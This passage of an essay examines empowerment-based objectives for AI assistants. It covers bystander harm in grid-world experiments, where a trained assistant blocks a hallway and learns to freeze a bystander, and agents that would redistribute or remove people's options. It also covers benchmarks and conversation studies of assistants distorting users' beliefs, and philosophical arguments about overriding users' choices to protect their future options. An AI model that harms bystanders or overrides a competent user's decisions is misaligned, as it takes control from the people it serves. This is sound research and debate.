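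A capability-maximising agent could take the loss of skill into account if it also considered what people could do without it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent plan as if it might stop working at any step, which should discourage it from making people depend on it too much. Suppose an assistant can either do a woman's paperwork or teach her to do it. If it does the paperwork, she has 5 bits of power while the assistant is working and 1 bit when it isn't, because she has forgotten how to do it herself. If it teaches her, she has 4 bits either way. With the settings for inequality used earlier, their objective favours doing the paperwork for her only if the assistant expects to be out of action less than one day in fifteen. The failure rate that designers choose for the agent to assume therefore affects how dependent people may become.

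This does not answer the other objection. A person can be skilled, well informed and able to manage alone, and still judge her life by a standard that came from a machine. Her measured power would be as high as before, because the measure ignores where her goals came from.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They warn that this becomes paternalism if a system has hidden values, pushes users towards a narrow set of values and calls its nudges benevolent. They look to consent to avoid this, contrasting consented guidance, where a user authorises a system to help her act on her higher-order goals, with technocratic imposition, where somebody else defines or enforces those goals. They think some people may want an assistant that just follows instructions, while others must be able to choose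 one that holds them to their long-term aims.

Consent matters in the case of the late-night snacker. If she has asked the engine to rearrange the menu in the evening, she has decided that the snack is a lapse and not a pleasure. But designers still have to decide how much she must know about the engine's methods, and whether her wish to be left alone at ten o'clock cancels the permission she gave at noon. Renewed consent is harder to interpret. After ten years of guidance, her decision to continue is partly a product of that guidance, and asking her again can't remove its influence. Letting her make some decisions without the engine would at least let her compare her choices with and without it.

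### What assistants do now

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they believe support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape her future through her actions. For each behaviour, they selected 500 varied messages from 3,000 that a language model had written as imaginary users. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply by deducting points from ten. The table shows the average scores across all 25 models.

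| Behaviour | Average score | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for missing information | 24.2% | Four of the newest scored 62% to 81%, while 12 older ones scored under 10% |
| Respects unusual values | 42.1% | Meta's models averaged 56.2%, Anthropic's 25.1% |
| Corrects misinformation | 39.6% | xAI's models did best, at 50.6% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, xAI's 17.8% |
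| Helps the user to learn | 33.5% | Claude Opus 4.1 did best, at 62.0% |
| Keeps social boundaries | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 only 12.7% |

The test of unusual values is the most relevant to the dispute about choice engines. The imaginary user cares strongly about something arbitrary, such as palindromes, and faces a decision where following that value would mean giving up money or another conventional benefit. A model lost points if it steered her towards the conventional benefit. Sturgeon and colleagues avoided political and religious values to keep safety filters from affecting the results, so the scores may not apply to religious choices such as entering a convent.

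In the test of important decisions, the user asks the model to make a choice for her, such as whether to quit her job. She says that she will act on the answer and gives a reason for not deciding herself, such as stress. Models typically expressed reluctance but still made a recommendation. It is debatable whether this reduces her agency, because a recommendation with reasons can help her think and she remains free to ignore it. Refusing to recommend anything would give her less help than she asked for. Anthropic's models scored highest on leaving decisions to users and lowest on respecting unusual values, so an assistant can leave decisions to users while still pushing its own idea of what is sensible.

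Sturgeon and colleagues say developers shouldn't treat the scores as a target. All the tests are in English and last one turn, so they can't detect influence that builds up over months. The newest models tested were GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer ones have since replaced. To check o3's marking, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. The model's marks are therefore about as good as one could expect, but people disagree about what supports agency.

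Language models can also change beliefs for the better. Sturgeon and colleagues cite research by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with a language model substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A system that can talk people out of false beliefs could presumably also persuade them of new ones, so it matters how often models mislead people in real conversations.

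*Who's in Charge?* classifies 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, by their potential to distort what users believe about reality, what they value or how they act. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort beliefs about reality, found in an estimated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Actual disempowerment was rarer than the potential for it.

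The risk varies widely by subject. Software development and similar technical work made up about 40% of the conversations and carried minimal risk. If it carried none, the rate for everything else would be about one in 800. The risk per person is also hard to infer from the rate per conversation. Someone who had one conversation a day, each with an independent 0.076% risk, would have a 24% chance of at least one such conversation within a year. But the risk is higher when users are vulnerable, so fewer people than that would be affected, some of them repeatedly.

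These figures come from one week of conversations with one company's product. They count conversations that could disempower someone and don't measure how many people ended up worse off. They are still relevant to Mitelut and colleagues' argument, because users rated such conversations more favourably than average, so training an assistant on user feedback alone would reward it for producing more of them.

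## When one person's capabilities cost another's

An assistant that gives one person more options often uses up things that other people also need, such as space, time and money. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager whose scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and the most popular hours. The manager can meet whenever she likes, but her colleagues struggle to arrange their own meetings. The colleagues are bystanders, people whom an assistant affects while it serves someone else, and the assistant's objective does not refer to them.

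### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues measure the loss by comparing two assistants in the same world, with the same user and the same bystander. One is the trained assistant, and the other is a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random. For each, they add up the bystander's effective empowerment over time with a discount factor. If J is that total, the bystander's disempowerment is

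D = J(reference) − J(trained)

The trained assistant has disempowered the bystander if D is above zero. This measure includes losses that would not show up in a list of reachable outcomes. Suppose a manager's assistant starts picking the hour of a colleague's weekly meeting. The meeting can still take place at any hour, but the colleague's actions now have less effect on which hour it is.

Whether a bystander gains or loses depends on what the robot is compared with, much as whether an act counts as interference depends on the baseline. In an invented example, she totals 30 bits with no assistant present, 20 with a robot that moves at random and 22 with the trained robot. The trained robot leaves her with 2 bits more than the random one does, but 8 fewer than she would have with no assistant.

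Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about trade-off actions, which give the user more empowerment than the reference assistant would, now and later, but give the bystander less. The bystander ends up disempowered if the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant does and her resulting loss exceeds whatever she gains in other ways. This follows almost directly from the assumption that her losses exceed her gains. The theorem is useful mainly because it helps designers know which actions to look for. The clearest example is closing a narrow passage when this helps the user.

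### Blocking the hallway

The experiments take place in Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with a simulated user, a simulated bystander, an assistant, and boxes that neither person can walk through. Each person heads for a goal, earns a point for reaching it, and then usually gets a new goal somewhere else. The assistant learns to raise the user's empowerment without knowing either person's goal.

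In one layout, the user starts in a corner. The trained assistant pushes a box into a hallway, which gives the user more room but shuts the bystander in. According to Yang and colleagues, the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had moved aside. It could also have pulled the box back later, but never did. An assistant whose objective has no term for the bystander has no reason to avoid harming her, even when it could do so without leaving the user worse off.

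Limiting the assistant's abilities didn't solve the problem. When it could push boxes but not pull them, the user gained less, and the bystander lost about as much as before. In another layout, the assistant could move any box from a distance and could also freeze the bystander for four steps. It froze her more and more often as training went on, although its only reward was for the user's empowerment. Presumably the user's moves have more predictable results when the bystander can't get in the way.

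The first version of the paper, posted in November 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers*, used hand-designed layouts. It also included 110 variants of one layout, made by moving the goals and a key, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. The bystander lost empowerment even when the two people had different goals, so the cause was the shared space.

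The latest version adds the theorem and a program that generates worlds at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of these worlds, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. Changing the objective made a large difference even in the same layouts. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a capable assistant with the right objective could help its user more and harm bystanders less.

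These percentages come from layouts that give the user a lot to gain and the bystander a lot to lose, so they don't estimate how often an assistant in an office or a hospital would harm bystanders. The program places the user in a cramped spot, surrounds her with boxes and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's path. The simulated bystander also follows a fixed method of planning her route, whereas a real colleague might complain or start booking the rooms first.

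The measurement also differs from the definition. Like the woman who always takes the blue door, people who always take the shortest route would have very little effective empowerment because they are so predictable. Yang and colleagues therefore try each of a person's possible next moves equally often, then simulate everyone, including the assistant, moving at random. This estimates how much room the bystander has to move, but not whether the assistant would stop her from using it. An assistant that closed the hallway only when she approached would score as harmless while she was elsewhere.

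### Serving both people

An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward than when the assistant served only the user, but the user earned significantly less.

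Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is a good trade-off, since that depends on whose interests the assistant should serve. An employer might gladly accept it for a scheduling assistant that affects a whole office. A patient who relies on a robot to get out of bed has a stronger claim to its full assistance. Yang and colleagues also point out that the assistant would have to know what actions are open to every bystander, which is much harder in a railway station than on a grid.

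Adding up bits also gives each bit equal weight, no matter who has it. If the user goes from 8 bits to 10 while the bystander falls from 1 bit to 0, the sum rises by 1, even though the bystander has no choice left.

### Giving more weight to the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives the least powerful people much more weight:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is a person's goal-based power in bits. The sum has one term for each person, and the larger the sum, the lower P is. The designers choose ξ (the Greek letter xi), which must be above 0. If ξ is 1, the term is 1 for someone with 0 bits, 0.5 for 1 bit and about 0.001 for 10 bits. Raising a person from 0 bits to 1 therefore lowers the sum by 0.5, while raising a person from 9 bits to 10 lowers it by only about 0.001.

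Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. One axiom requires P to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their positions. Another requires P to stay the same when an all-powerful person is added. They chose such axioms because they worry mainly about people losing power, and so care little how much the most powerful gain.

The hallway shows how the formula differs from a plain sum. The table uses invented figures and sets ξ to 1.

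| What the assistant does | User | Bystander | Plain sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 | −0.17 |
| Frees the user and partly blocks the hallway | 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 | 0.68 |
| Frees the user and leaves the hallway clear | 3 bits | 3 bits | 6 | 2.00 |

Both totals favour leaving the hallway clear. If that were impossible, both would favour partly blocking it, because the user gains more than the bystander loses. P gives a stronger reason to do so, since the user starts with nothing.

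### The price of a last choice

In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 to protect what they call a person's last binary choice. With this setting, if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to any single other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for it. They relate this to minimal individual rights in welfare economics.

The protection works when only two people are involved. If both have 1 bit, the terms add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and P is 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1, so the sum stays above 1 and P stays below 0 however much the other gains. But it fails when more people gain, or when the person who gains starts with nothing:

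| Power before | Power after | P before | P after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 and any amount | 0 | Below 0 |
| 1, 1 and 1 | 0, 3 and 3 | −0.58 | −0.32 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 2 | −0.58 | −0.32 |

In the second row, an agent that maximises P would take away one person's last choice to give two others eight options each instead of two. It would do the same to give them any number above four each. In the third row, it would take away one person's last choice to give four options to someone who had no choice.

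Heitzig and Potham state the general condition in their 2026 version. If everyone involved has 1 bit, taking one person's last bit can't be made up by gains to *k* others when

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

The formula protects a person from a loss that benefits only one other person when ξ is 1, three others when ξ is 2, and 1,023 others when ξ is 10. The number of people who must gain to outweigh the loss also rises with what they already have. When ξ is 1, at least five others must gain if they start with 3 bits each, and at least 513 if they start with 10 bits each.

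Designers could raise ξ to about 33, at which point the protection would hold even against gains to everyone on Earth. But the formula would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful. An agent would cut the options of seven billion people from eight each to four in order to raise one person from 1 bit to 1.1.

The formula therefore gives a person's last choice a finite weight, whereas a right to keep that choice would hold even when a third person stood to gain. Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, particularly this level of aversion to inequality. Someone who believes in rights could reply that the aversion is too strong, because it requires large sacrifices from people who are better off, and also too weak, because enough gains to others can still outweigh anyone's last choice.

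### Taking from one person to give to another

An agent that maximises P has a reason to redistribute power as well as to create it. Suppose, again with ξ at 1, that Anna can reach 16 goals and Ben can reach 4. The agent would take 7 goals from Anna if this gave Ben one more, because Ben's term would fall by 0.05 and Anna's would rise by slightly less. When people have similar amounts of power, the agent would trade at a rate much closer to one for one. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham calculate that if two people have the same large number of options, the agent must give the second person two options to justify taking one from the first. If the second person already has twice as many, it must give five.

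Dividing new resources is less controversial. Heitzig and Potham expect the agent to split them equally between two people unless each person's power rises steeply enough with the amount they receive. For example, if an operation costs £10,000 and half an operation is useless, giving each of two patients £5,000 helps neither. Giving all the money to one patient raises P, but P rises by the same amount whichever patient gets it if they start with equal power and would benefit equally. Whether the money already belongs to one of them doesn't affect the calculation.

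Governments also tax some people to help others, so redistribution alone isn't an objection to this agent. But taxes follow published rules that voters can change, whereas the agent would decide case by case what to take from whom. Under Pettit's account of freedom, the agent would dominate people if nobody could check its decisions, even if every transfer were fair.

### Preventing harm and promoting power

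Now suppose the assistant can free the user only by shutting the bystander in completely. The user goes from 0 bits to 3, and the bystander goes from 3 to 0. P stays the same, because under one of the axioms P can't depend on who has which amount. If the user would get 4 bits instead of 3, P rises and the assistant shuts the bystander in. A side constraint against obstructing people would forbid both exchanges.

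The usual reason for restricting someone is to stop her from harming others, and this normally justifies restricting only the person who threatens the harm. If the bystander had deliberately barricaded the user with the boxes, holding her back while the assistant removed them might be justified. But in the hallway case she has done nothing wrong, and shutting her in is merely useful. P doesn't depend on who put the boxes there, so it can support restricting an innocent person as readily as a dangerous one.

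Many losses of power also aren't harms that justify interference. A new bakery can take away as many of an established baker's options as arson would, but only arson is illegal. An agent that maximised P would have a reason to discourage the new bakery if the established baker's loss outweighed the gains to the newcomer and the customers. Similarly, the manager's colleagues may have no complaint about losing one meeting room to her. They have a stronger complaint if her assistant takes every room each week, but an office limit on bookings would deal with that more simply than a formula for everybody's power.

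Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to be even less willing to supply the means to harm others than the means of self-harm, because it is averse to inequality. Their formula doesn't always support this. Suppose two neighbours can each reach eight goals, and one asks for a tool that would let her reach a ninth. With ξ at 1, and considering only the immediate result, the agent supplies the tool if the chance that she uses it to reduce herself to 0 bits is below about 1.6%. The limit is also about 1.6% if the risk is that she reduces her neighbour to 0 bits.

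Their expectation is right when a harm of a fixed size falls on somebody weaker. Taking one bit from a person with 1 bit adds 0.5 to the sum, while taking one from a person with 3 bits adds only 0.125. But the harm counts for more because the victim has less power, whether or not she agreed to the risk. The calculation therefore doesn't distinguish paternalism from protecting other people, so an adult who knowingly risks her own future gets no more freedom to do so than one who risks her neighbour's.

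### Who counts

P also depends on which people the designers include. Every extra person with a finite amount of power adds a term to the sum and lowers P. If *n* people each have I bits, the formula reduces to

P = ξI − log₂ n

When ξ is 1, doubling the population lowers P by 1 bit unless everyone's power rises by 1 bit. An agent that counts people only from birth therefore has a reason to prevent births. If it instead counts possible people from the start, with 0 bits until they are born, it has a reason to bring about as many births as it can.

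Deaths raise a similar problem. When one of three people with 3 bits each dies, P falls from 1.42 to −0.32 if the agent still counts the dead person, with 0 bits. If it stops counting them, P rises to 2, so an agent that maximised P would have a reason to kill. Designers can avoid this by always counting the dead, and Heitzig and Potham use a fixed set of people in their model. They acknowledge that questions about population ethics and who counts as human are likely to arise on a very large scale, as they do in theories of welfare. Judging by the arithmetic above, designers probably need answers as soon as an agent can affect a single birth or death.

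### Power that people hold together

One axiom makes P depend only on the power of individuals. But people can do many things only as a group, such as hold a strike or win an election, and an agent that scores each person separately can undervalue these abilities.

Suppose 101 villagers vote on whether to keep their school open, and the agent assumes that each is equally likely to want either result. Whichever way a villager votes, she gets her way about 54% of the time. If these are the only two goals, her power is log₂(0.54² + 0.54²), or about −0.78 bits. If the agent abolishes the vote and always keeps the school open, one goal is certain and the other impossible, so every villager's power rises to 0 bits.

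Counting the village as a group reverses this result. By voting together, the villagers can bring about either outcome with certainty, so they have 1 bit with the vote and 0 without it. Heitzig and Potham mention this option in a footnote. The agent would measure which shared goals each group could attain, and P would add up the power of every possible group instead of every individual.

They don't develop the idea of counting a group's power, and it would be hard to apply. Thirty people form more than a billion possible groups, and most of those groups would have no recognisable shared goals. Some groups would also gain power by taking it from an individual. Two parents would have more power as a pair if they could decide whom their daughter marries, and an agent that counted the pair would have to weigh that against her own power to decide. Many people would say that the agent should give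 no weight to the parents' loss of this power.

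## Whether protecting future choices justifies overriding present ones

An assistant that freezes a woman's account so that she can afford more projects next year takes away one choice to protect others. The case for letting it do so has four premises:

1. What matters in choice is the range of valuable things a person can do and be over time.
2. Some choices shrink that range.
3. An agent can sometimes prevent such a choice at a smaller cost to the range.
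4. Nothing else forbids the agent to prevent it.

If all four premises are true, the agent may override the choice. It doesn't have to, but an agent that maximised the range would do so whenever that widened the range. The earlier objections about near-copies and broom cupboards don't affect this argument, because the range includes only valuable things.

### Mill's slavery contract

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) opposed nearly all paternalism towards adults. He thought society could advise or persuade a person about her own affairs, or avoid her company, but could not force her to do anything for her own good. He made an exception for someone who sells himself into slavery, and agreed with English law, which treated such a contract as void.

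Mill argued that we leave people alone out of regard for their liberty, and because a person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty in one act. Because he can't leave, his staying is no longer evidence that he finds his situation bearable. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free".

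Mill's reasoning has a gap. The slave signed voluntarily, so by Mill's own standard his signature is some evidence that the bargain suited him, even though his staying is not. Perhaps he needed the money for his daughter's operation. To close the gap, Mill has to hold that keeping the power to choose matters more than being allowed to give it up, which is close to the first premise of the override argument.

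The law that Mill defends also does much less than an overriding agent would. It lets the man serve his master for as long as he is willing, even for forty years. The courts only refuse to enforce his decision once he wants to leave. The example therefore supports an assistant that refuses to help hold someone against their will. It gives little support to one that freezes an account, because that stops a woman from doing what she wants now.

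Mill thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery, but only within limits, because ordinary life continually requires people to accept restrictions on their freedom. Wilhelm von Humboldt had argued that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by declaring the wish to. Mill found this too simple, because someone who encourages others to build their lives around his promises then owes them something. He still thought people should have some freedom to withdraw from nearly every agreement, except perhaps those about money. The woman's investment in the restaurant is an agreement about money, so Mill's exception for slavery doesn't extend to it.

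### Dworkin's insurance policy

In *Paternalism* (1972), the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended more generally the kind of paternalism that preserves people's ability to choose. He found two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is that people usually know their own interests best, which Dworkin thought could support a presumption against interference but not an absolute ban. The second is that choosing for oneself has value whatever one chooses. Dworkin argued that this second argument allows some paternalism, because some restrictions preserve a person's ability to consider and carry out her own decisions.

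People know that they are sometimes ignorant, frightened or weak-willed. Dworkin therefore thought it would be rational for them to accept certain restrictions in advance, as insurance against their own mistakes. The restrictions would apply to decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible. His examples include taking addictive drugs, which can leave a person unable to make reasoned choices later.

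Dworkin set strict limits on paternalistic interference. The authorities must prove both the harm and its likelihood, and they must use any less restrictive method available, even at great expense. For suicide, he suggested a waiting period and perhaps a meeting with a board that included a member of the person's own choosing. The board would have to talk to the person, but its approval would not be necessary. His proposal would therefore allow delay and advice but no permanent veto, even though suicide ends all future choices.

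However, nobody has taken out this insurance. Dworkin asks what fully rational people would accept, and says that the result is close to a blank cheque. He relies on elected representatives to fill it in. A company that builds an assistant has no such mandate. If its designers ask what rational users would accept, they may well settle on whatever they had already planned to build.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a narrower rule. As Arneson (1980) summarises it in *Mill versus Paternalism*, the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially involuntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is voluntary. Feinberg's rule depends on how a person is choosing now, while Dworkin's also depends on what she will be able to choose later. Only Dworkin's could justify stopping a calm, well-informed adult, so the argument for overriding present choices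 to protect future ones needs a rule like his.

### The same options by different routes

Suppose two women have been sterilised. One asked for the operation because she wanted other things from life, while a government imposed it on the other to limit the population. If they are alike in every other way, they can do and be the same things, so the first premise gives no reason to object to one operation more than the other.

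In *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, the philosopher Jessica Begon (2015) argues that capability theorists should object to sterilisation only when the government imposes it. People may limit their own future options, but nobody may do it for them without consulting them. A woman sterilised against her will loses a valuable opportunity, but Begon thinks the more important wrong is that the government has insulted her agency by treating her as unable to judge her own interests.

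Sen's work supports this objection. He distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which concerns the goals she has reason to pursue whether or not they benefit her. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger exercises agency, even if the operation leaves her able to do slightly less. He also treats process as an aspect of freedom, and Natasha lost that aspect when somebody forced her to go out.

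A defender of the override argument can reply that deciding for oneself is one of the valuable things in the range. Overriding a woman's decision is then a loss, but an agent could still accept it today to protect ten of her decisions next year. For Begon, respecting a decision is a way of treating the person who makes it, so an agent that overrides the woman today doesn't treat her with respect, even if it lets her decide ten things next year.

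Begon accepts G. A. Cohen's point that people can benefit from things they did nothing to bring about, such as living in a place free of malaria. Overriding a person's choice could therefore leave her better off and still be wrong. Begon is writing about governments, and a friend who hides a person's cigarettes wrongs her less than a government that bans them. But an assistant that controls a person's money and doors has some of a government's power over her, and she can't easily stop using it.

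Her account is weaker on which choices deserve this protection. Following Feinberg, she wants a choice to be free from coercion, informed, carefully considered, based on sound reasoning and made in a clear emotional state. Few people meet all those conditions when they decide to marry, so an agent that applied them strictly could override almost any important decision.

### Commitments that have to close options

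Suppose a protester asks her friends to tie her to a tree that a contractor wants to fell. For the next two days she can do very little. The protest works because she has given up the option to leave. If she could step away whenever the saws came near, the contractor could just wait until she lost her nerve.

Vows, promises and parenthood also work partly by closing off options. A promise is useful to the other person because it limits what the promiser may do later. A nun who takes a lifelong vow gives up other lives, and giving them up is part of the life she chooses. The second premise, that some choices shrink a person's range, is still true here, but it doesn't follow that anything has gone wrong. These people have used their freedom for something that an uncommitted person can't have.

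Defenders of empowerment reply that many choices that seem to reduce a person's options actually exchange one kind of option for another. Someone who spends her savings on friends has less money but more people to call on, and someone who has a child gains options that only parents have. This is often true, but it means that whether a person has fewer options overall depends on how we count them.

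Suppose a 25-year-old woman could enter any of three professions and would stay in the one she chose until she retired at 65. Adding up the number of professions open to her each year gives 40 if she chooses immediately and 120 if she never chooses. An agent that maximised this total would keep her undecided until 65, much as the copilot kept the lander hovering.

We could instead count whole careers of forty years. At 25 she has three of these open to her, but if she waits a year she has none, so waiting also closes options. This seems more accurate, but it means that every path reduces her options. The agent has to weigh the loss of a forty-year career in medicine against the loss of a year in which to think. It can't do that by counting options, so it has to know what she cares about.

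### When the forecast is wrong

The third premise, that prevention sometimes costs less than the choice it prevents, is easy to accept when somebody knows all the facts. An agent has to rely on a forecast. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the irreversible decisions people make is a mistake they would want someone to stop. The agent catches 95% of the mistakes and wrongly blocks 5% of the sound decisions. These are the results for 10,000 decisions, with invented figures:

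| | Agent blocks | Agent allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound decisions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The agent judges 95% of cases correctly, yet 84% of the decisions it blocks are sound, because sound decisions are much more common than mistakes. Dworkin adapts an old maxim about criminal trials and says it is better for ten people to ruin themselves than for one to lose her liberty unjustly. Taken as a ratio, this means the agent should block a decision only if it is at least 91% sure that the decision is a mistake. For at least 91% of its blocks to be correct, it would have to block fewer than about 1 in 1,000 sound decisions.

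An agent's average accuracy may also make its overrides look safer than they are. The agent intervenes where it forecasts the greatest loss, and it is more likely than usual to have overestimated the loss in those cases.

Overriding choices also causes harms that a calculation for a single decision leaves out. Suppose a woman's plans depend on moving abroad, having a child and buying a farm. If the agent wrongly blocks 1 in 20 such decisions, there is only about an 86% chance that it will allow all three. Once she knows this, she may stop making plans that depend on irreversible steps, and the agent will have narrowed her choices without blocking any of them.

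An agent that correctly forecasts the outcome of a choice can still judge that outcome by the wrong values. Dworkin distinguishes people who fail to act on their own values from people who give some of those values the wrong weight. Paternalism is easier to defend for someone who wants to stop smoking but lacks the willpower, since it imposes nothing she rejects. Dworkin also considers a man who knows the risks of driving without a seat belt but finds fastening it too much trouble. Dworkin thinks the man is irrational, because after a serious injury the man would admit that the inconvenience had not been so bad. But people often regret a sensible gamble after losing it, so regret after an accident is weak evidence that the choice was irrational.

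An agent might instead justify overriding a person's choice by predicting that she will later be grateful. Dworkin describes parents' control over a child as a wager that the child will later recognise its wisdom. This wager is less reliable with an adult, because the agent's own influence may have produced her later approval.

### The right to decide

The agent's forecast and measure could both be correct, just as a chess coach could be correct that her pupil is about to make a losing move. She can tell him so if the rules allow it, but she may not move the piece for him, because it is his game. The fourth premise implies that no similar limit applies to an agent intervening in a person's life.

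Whether protecting a person's future choices justifies overriding her present ones depends on what is wrong with paternalism. Cholbi (2016) finds two competing views in Mill. On one of them, paternalism is wrong because it interferes with a person's liberty, meaning her capacity to act as she desires. If this were the whole objection, more liberty next year could make up for less today. Dworkin also finds in Mill the idea that coercing a person for her own good denies her status as an independent being. More liberty next year doesn't make up for that, because the AI agent has already treated her as someone not entitled to decide for herself.

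Mill's rule for overriding someone's choice depends on whether harm is certain. If someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk that he will fall, people should warn him and let him cross, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children and people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly. An AI agent nearly always works with probabilities, so under this rule most of its overrides would have to become warnings.

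These exceptions require somebody to judge whether a person is fit to decide. Carter argues that respect can forbid such scrutiny. Once people have the minimum capacities of an adult agent, he thinks, others should treat them as opaque, which means not assessing how well they reason. An assistant that has read a woman's messages for years could score her judgement before every large decision. On Carter's view, the scoring would be disrespectful even if the assistant then did what she asked.

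Some assessment seems unavoidable, because doctors must check whether a confused patient can consent. Carter's idea is compatible with a minimum test. If a woman is slurring her words, an assistant could ask her a few questions without going on to grade her reasoning and give her orders more weight on days when she scores well.

### Whether the capability approach is itself paternalist

If valuing capabilities committed people to overriding choices, these objections would count against the whole capability approach. Nussbaum leaves functionings to the individual, with some exceptions. *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?* (Brune, 2018) identifies two besides compulsory schooling. People with severe mental impairments may be unable to consent to treatment, so governments should support their actual health. Some functionings, such as health and safety, also matter so much to other capabilities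 that governments may promote them among adults in general.

Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, points out a further exception in Nussbaum's earlier work. Nussbaum thought interference would frequently be justified when adults want "to sign away a major capability in a permanent way". According to Begon, the practices Nussbaum would prohibit for this reason include voluntary enslavement, suicide and drug use. Nussbaum was more cautious about hard drugs in *Creating Capabilities*, but her earlier position comes very close to accepting the override argument.

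Rutger Claassen argued in *Capability Paternalism* (2014) that exceptions like these are hard to contain, because protecting a capability often requires promoting the functioning that goes with it. Brune gives two reasons why capabilities and functionings are hard to separate. People acquire many capabilities by using them, since nobody learns to swim just by having access to a pool. Others also can't tell whether someone has a capability, or how well developed it is, until she uses it. An agent required to keep a woman capable of managing her money might therefore have to make her manage it occasionally, or at least test her.

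This argument is strong for children, who haven't yet developed these capabilities. For adults, it shows that learning a skill takes practice, but not that anyone may force them to practise. An assistant can offer a woman swimming lessons. If she declines and never learns to swim, she has given up an opportunity.

Séverine Deneulin (2002) argues that the capability approach can't avoid perfectionism, the view that governments may act on a judgement about what makes a life good. Anyone who turns the approach into policy has to make such a judgement to decide which of the things people could do are worth securing. Begon similarly argues that Nussbaum's approach would remain perfectionist even without paternalistic policies, because her list names opportunities for functionings she considers essential to a good life. But perfectionism doesn't always lead to paternalism. For example, a city that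 funds libraries but not casinos acts on a view of the good life without overriding anyone's decision.

Carter thinks that capability theorists waver between emphasising capabilities, to avoid paternalism, and emphasising functionings, to avoid fetishism, which here means prizing opportunities regardless of what people do with them. He examines three ways of relating capabilities and functionings and finds some paternalism in each, so he proposes a fourth, which also values freedom regardless of what it is for.

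Begon would keep a list, but of areas of life that people should control instead of functionings they should be able to achieve. A capability for health then means control over one's own health, including the power to neglect it. She argues, against Carter, that the capability approach can protect choices whatever their content and still treat some areas of life as more important than others, so that people have a claim to control their health but no similar claim to a Stradivarius.

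Begon's answer removes the agent's reason to prefer healthy choices, but it protects the woman's present choice only if designers treat it as a rule about who decides. If they instead tell the agent to maximise her control, the agent could still take control from her today to give her more next year. A rule about who decides would also let the woman give up control permanently. Begon accepts that people may do this in one area of life, as with sterilisation, and says she would not endorse Nussbaum's prohibitions.

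### Four decisions

A woman mistakenly tells her assistant to delete an archive when she means a draft. The fourth premise holds here because she doesn't want to lose the archive, so stopping the deletion would not oppose any decision of hers. Mill's traveller on the unsafe bridge is in the same position. The assistant need only delay briefly to ask her, and if there is no time to ask, it may hold the deletion and tell her at once. If she then repeats the order, the assistant no longer has grounds to treat it as a mistake. Overriding her because it thinks her unwise would require a different argument.

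**Refusal of life-saving treatment.** A competent adult refuses a blood transfusion because her religion forbids it. Death would end all her options and the transfusion would take only a few hours, so the second and third premises are at their strongest. But an override also needs the other two, and both are weak here. Dworkin accepts that a similar patient may care more about rejecting what he believes is impure than about going on living. The woman knows what will happen and the decision concerns her own body, so an assistant that controls the medical equipment should not start the transfusion. It may advise her, and ask her privately whether her relatives are pressing her and whether she knows about treatments that don't use blood. Waiting until she is unconscious to treat her would still be an override.

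Suppose an experienced climber plans a route with a 1% chance of death. She has forty years left and can do 100 valuable things each year, or 4,000 in total. On average, the climb would deprive her of 40 of these, while preventing it would deprive her of one. By this count, an agent should prevent any single activity with a risk of death above 1 in 4,000. If she had only ten years left, the limit would be 1 in 1,000, so the young would have the least freedom to take risks.

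The first premise matters most here, because the calculation treats the climb as one item out of 4,000. Dworkin points out that a ban on climbing may take away something central to a person's sense of who she is, whereas a seat belt hardly affects the drive. London and Heidari's conditions also rule out a ban if she knows the risks. An assistant should tell her about the weather and the state of the rock. If it is booking her cable car, it may wait a few minutes for her to read a storm warning, but should then book the ticket. Any danger to rescuers is a separate matter of harm to others.

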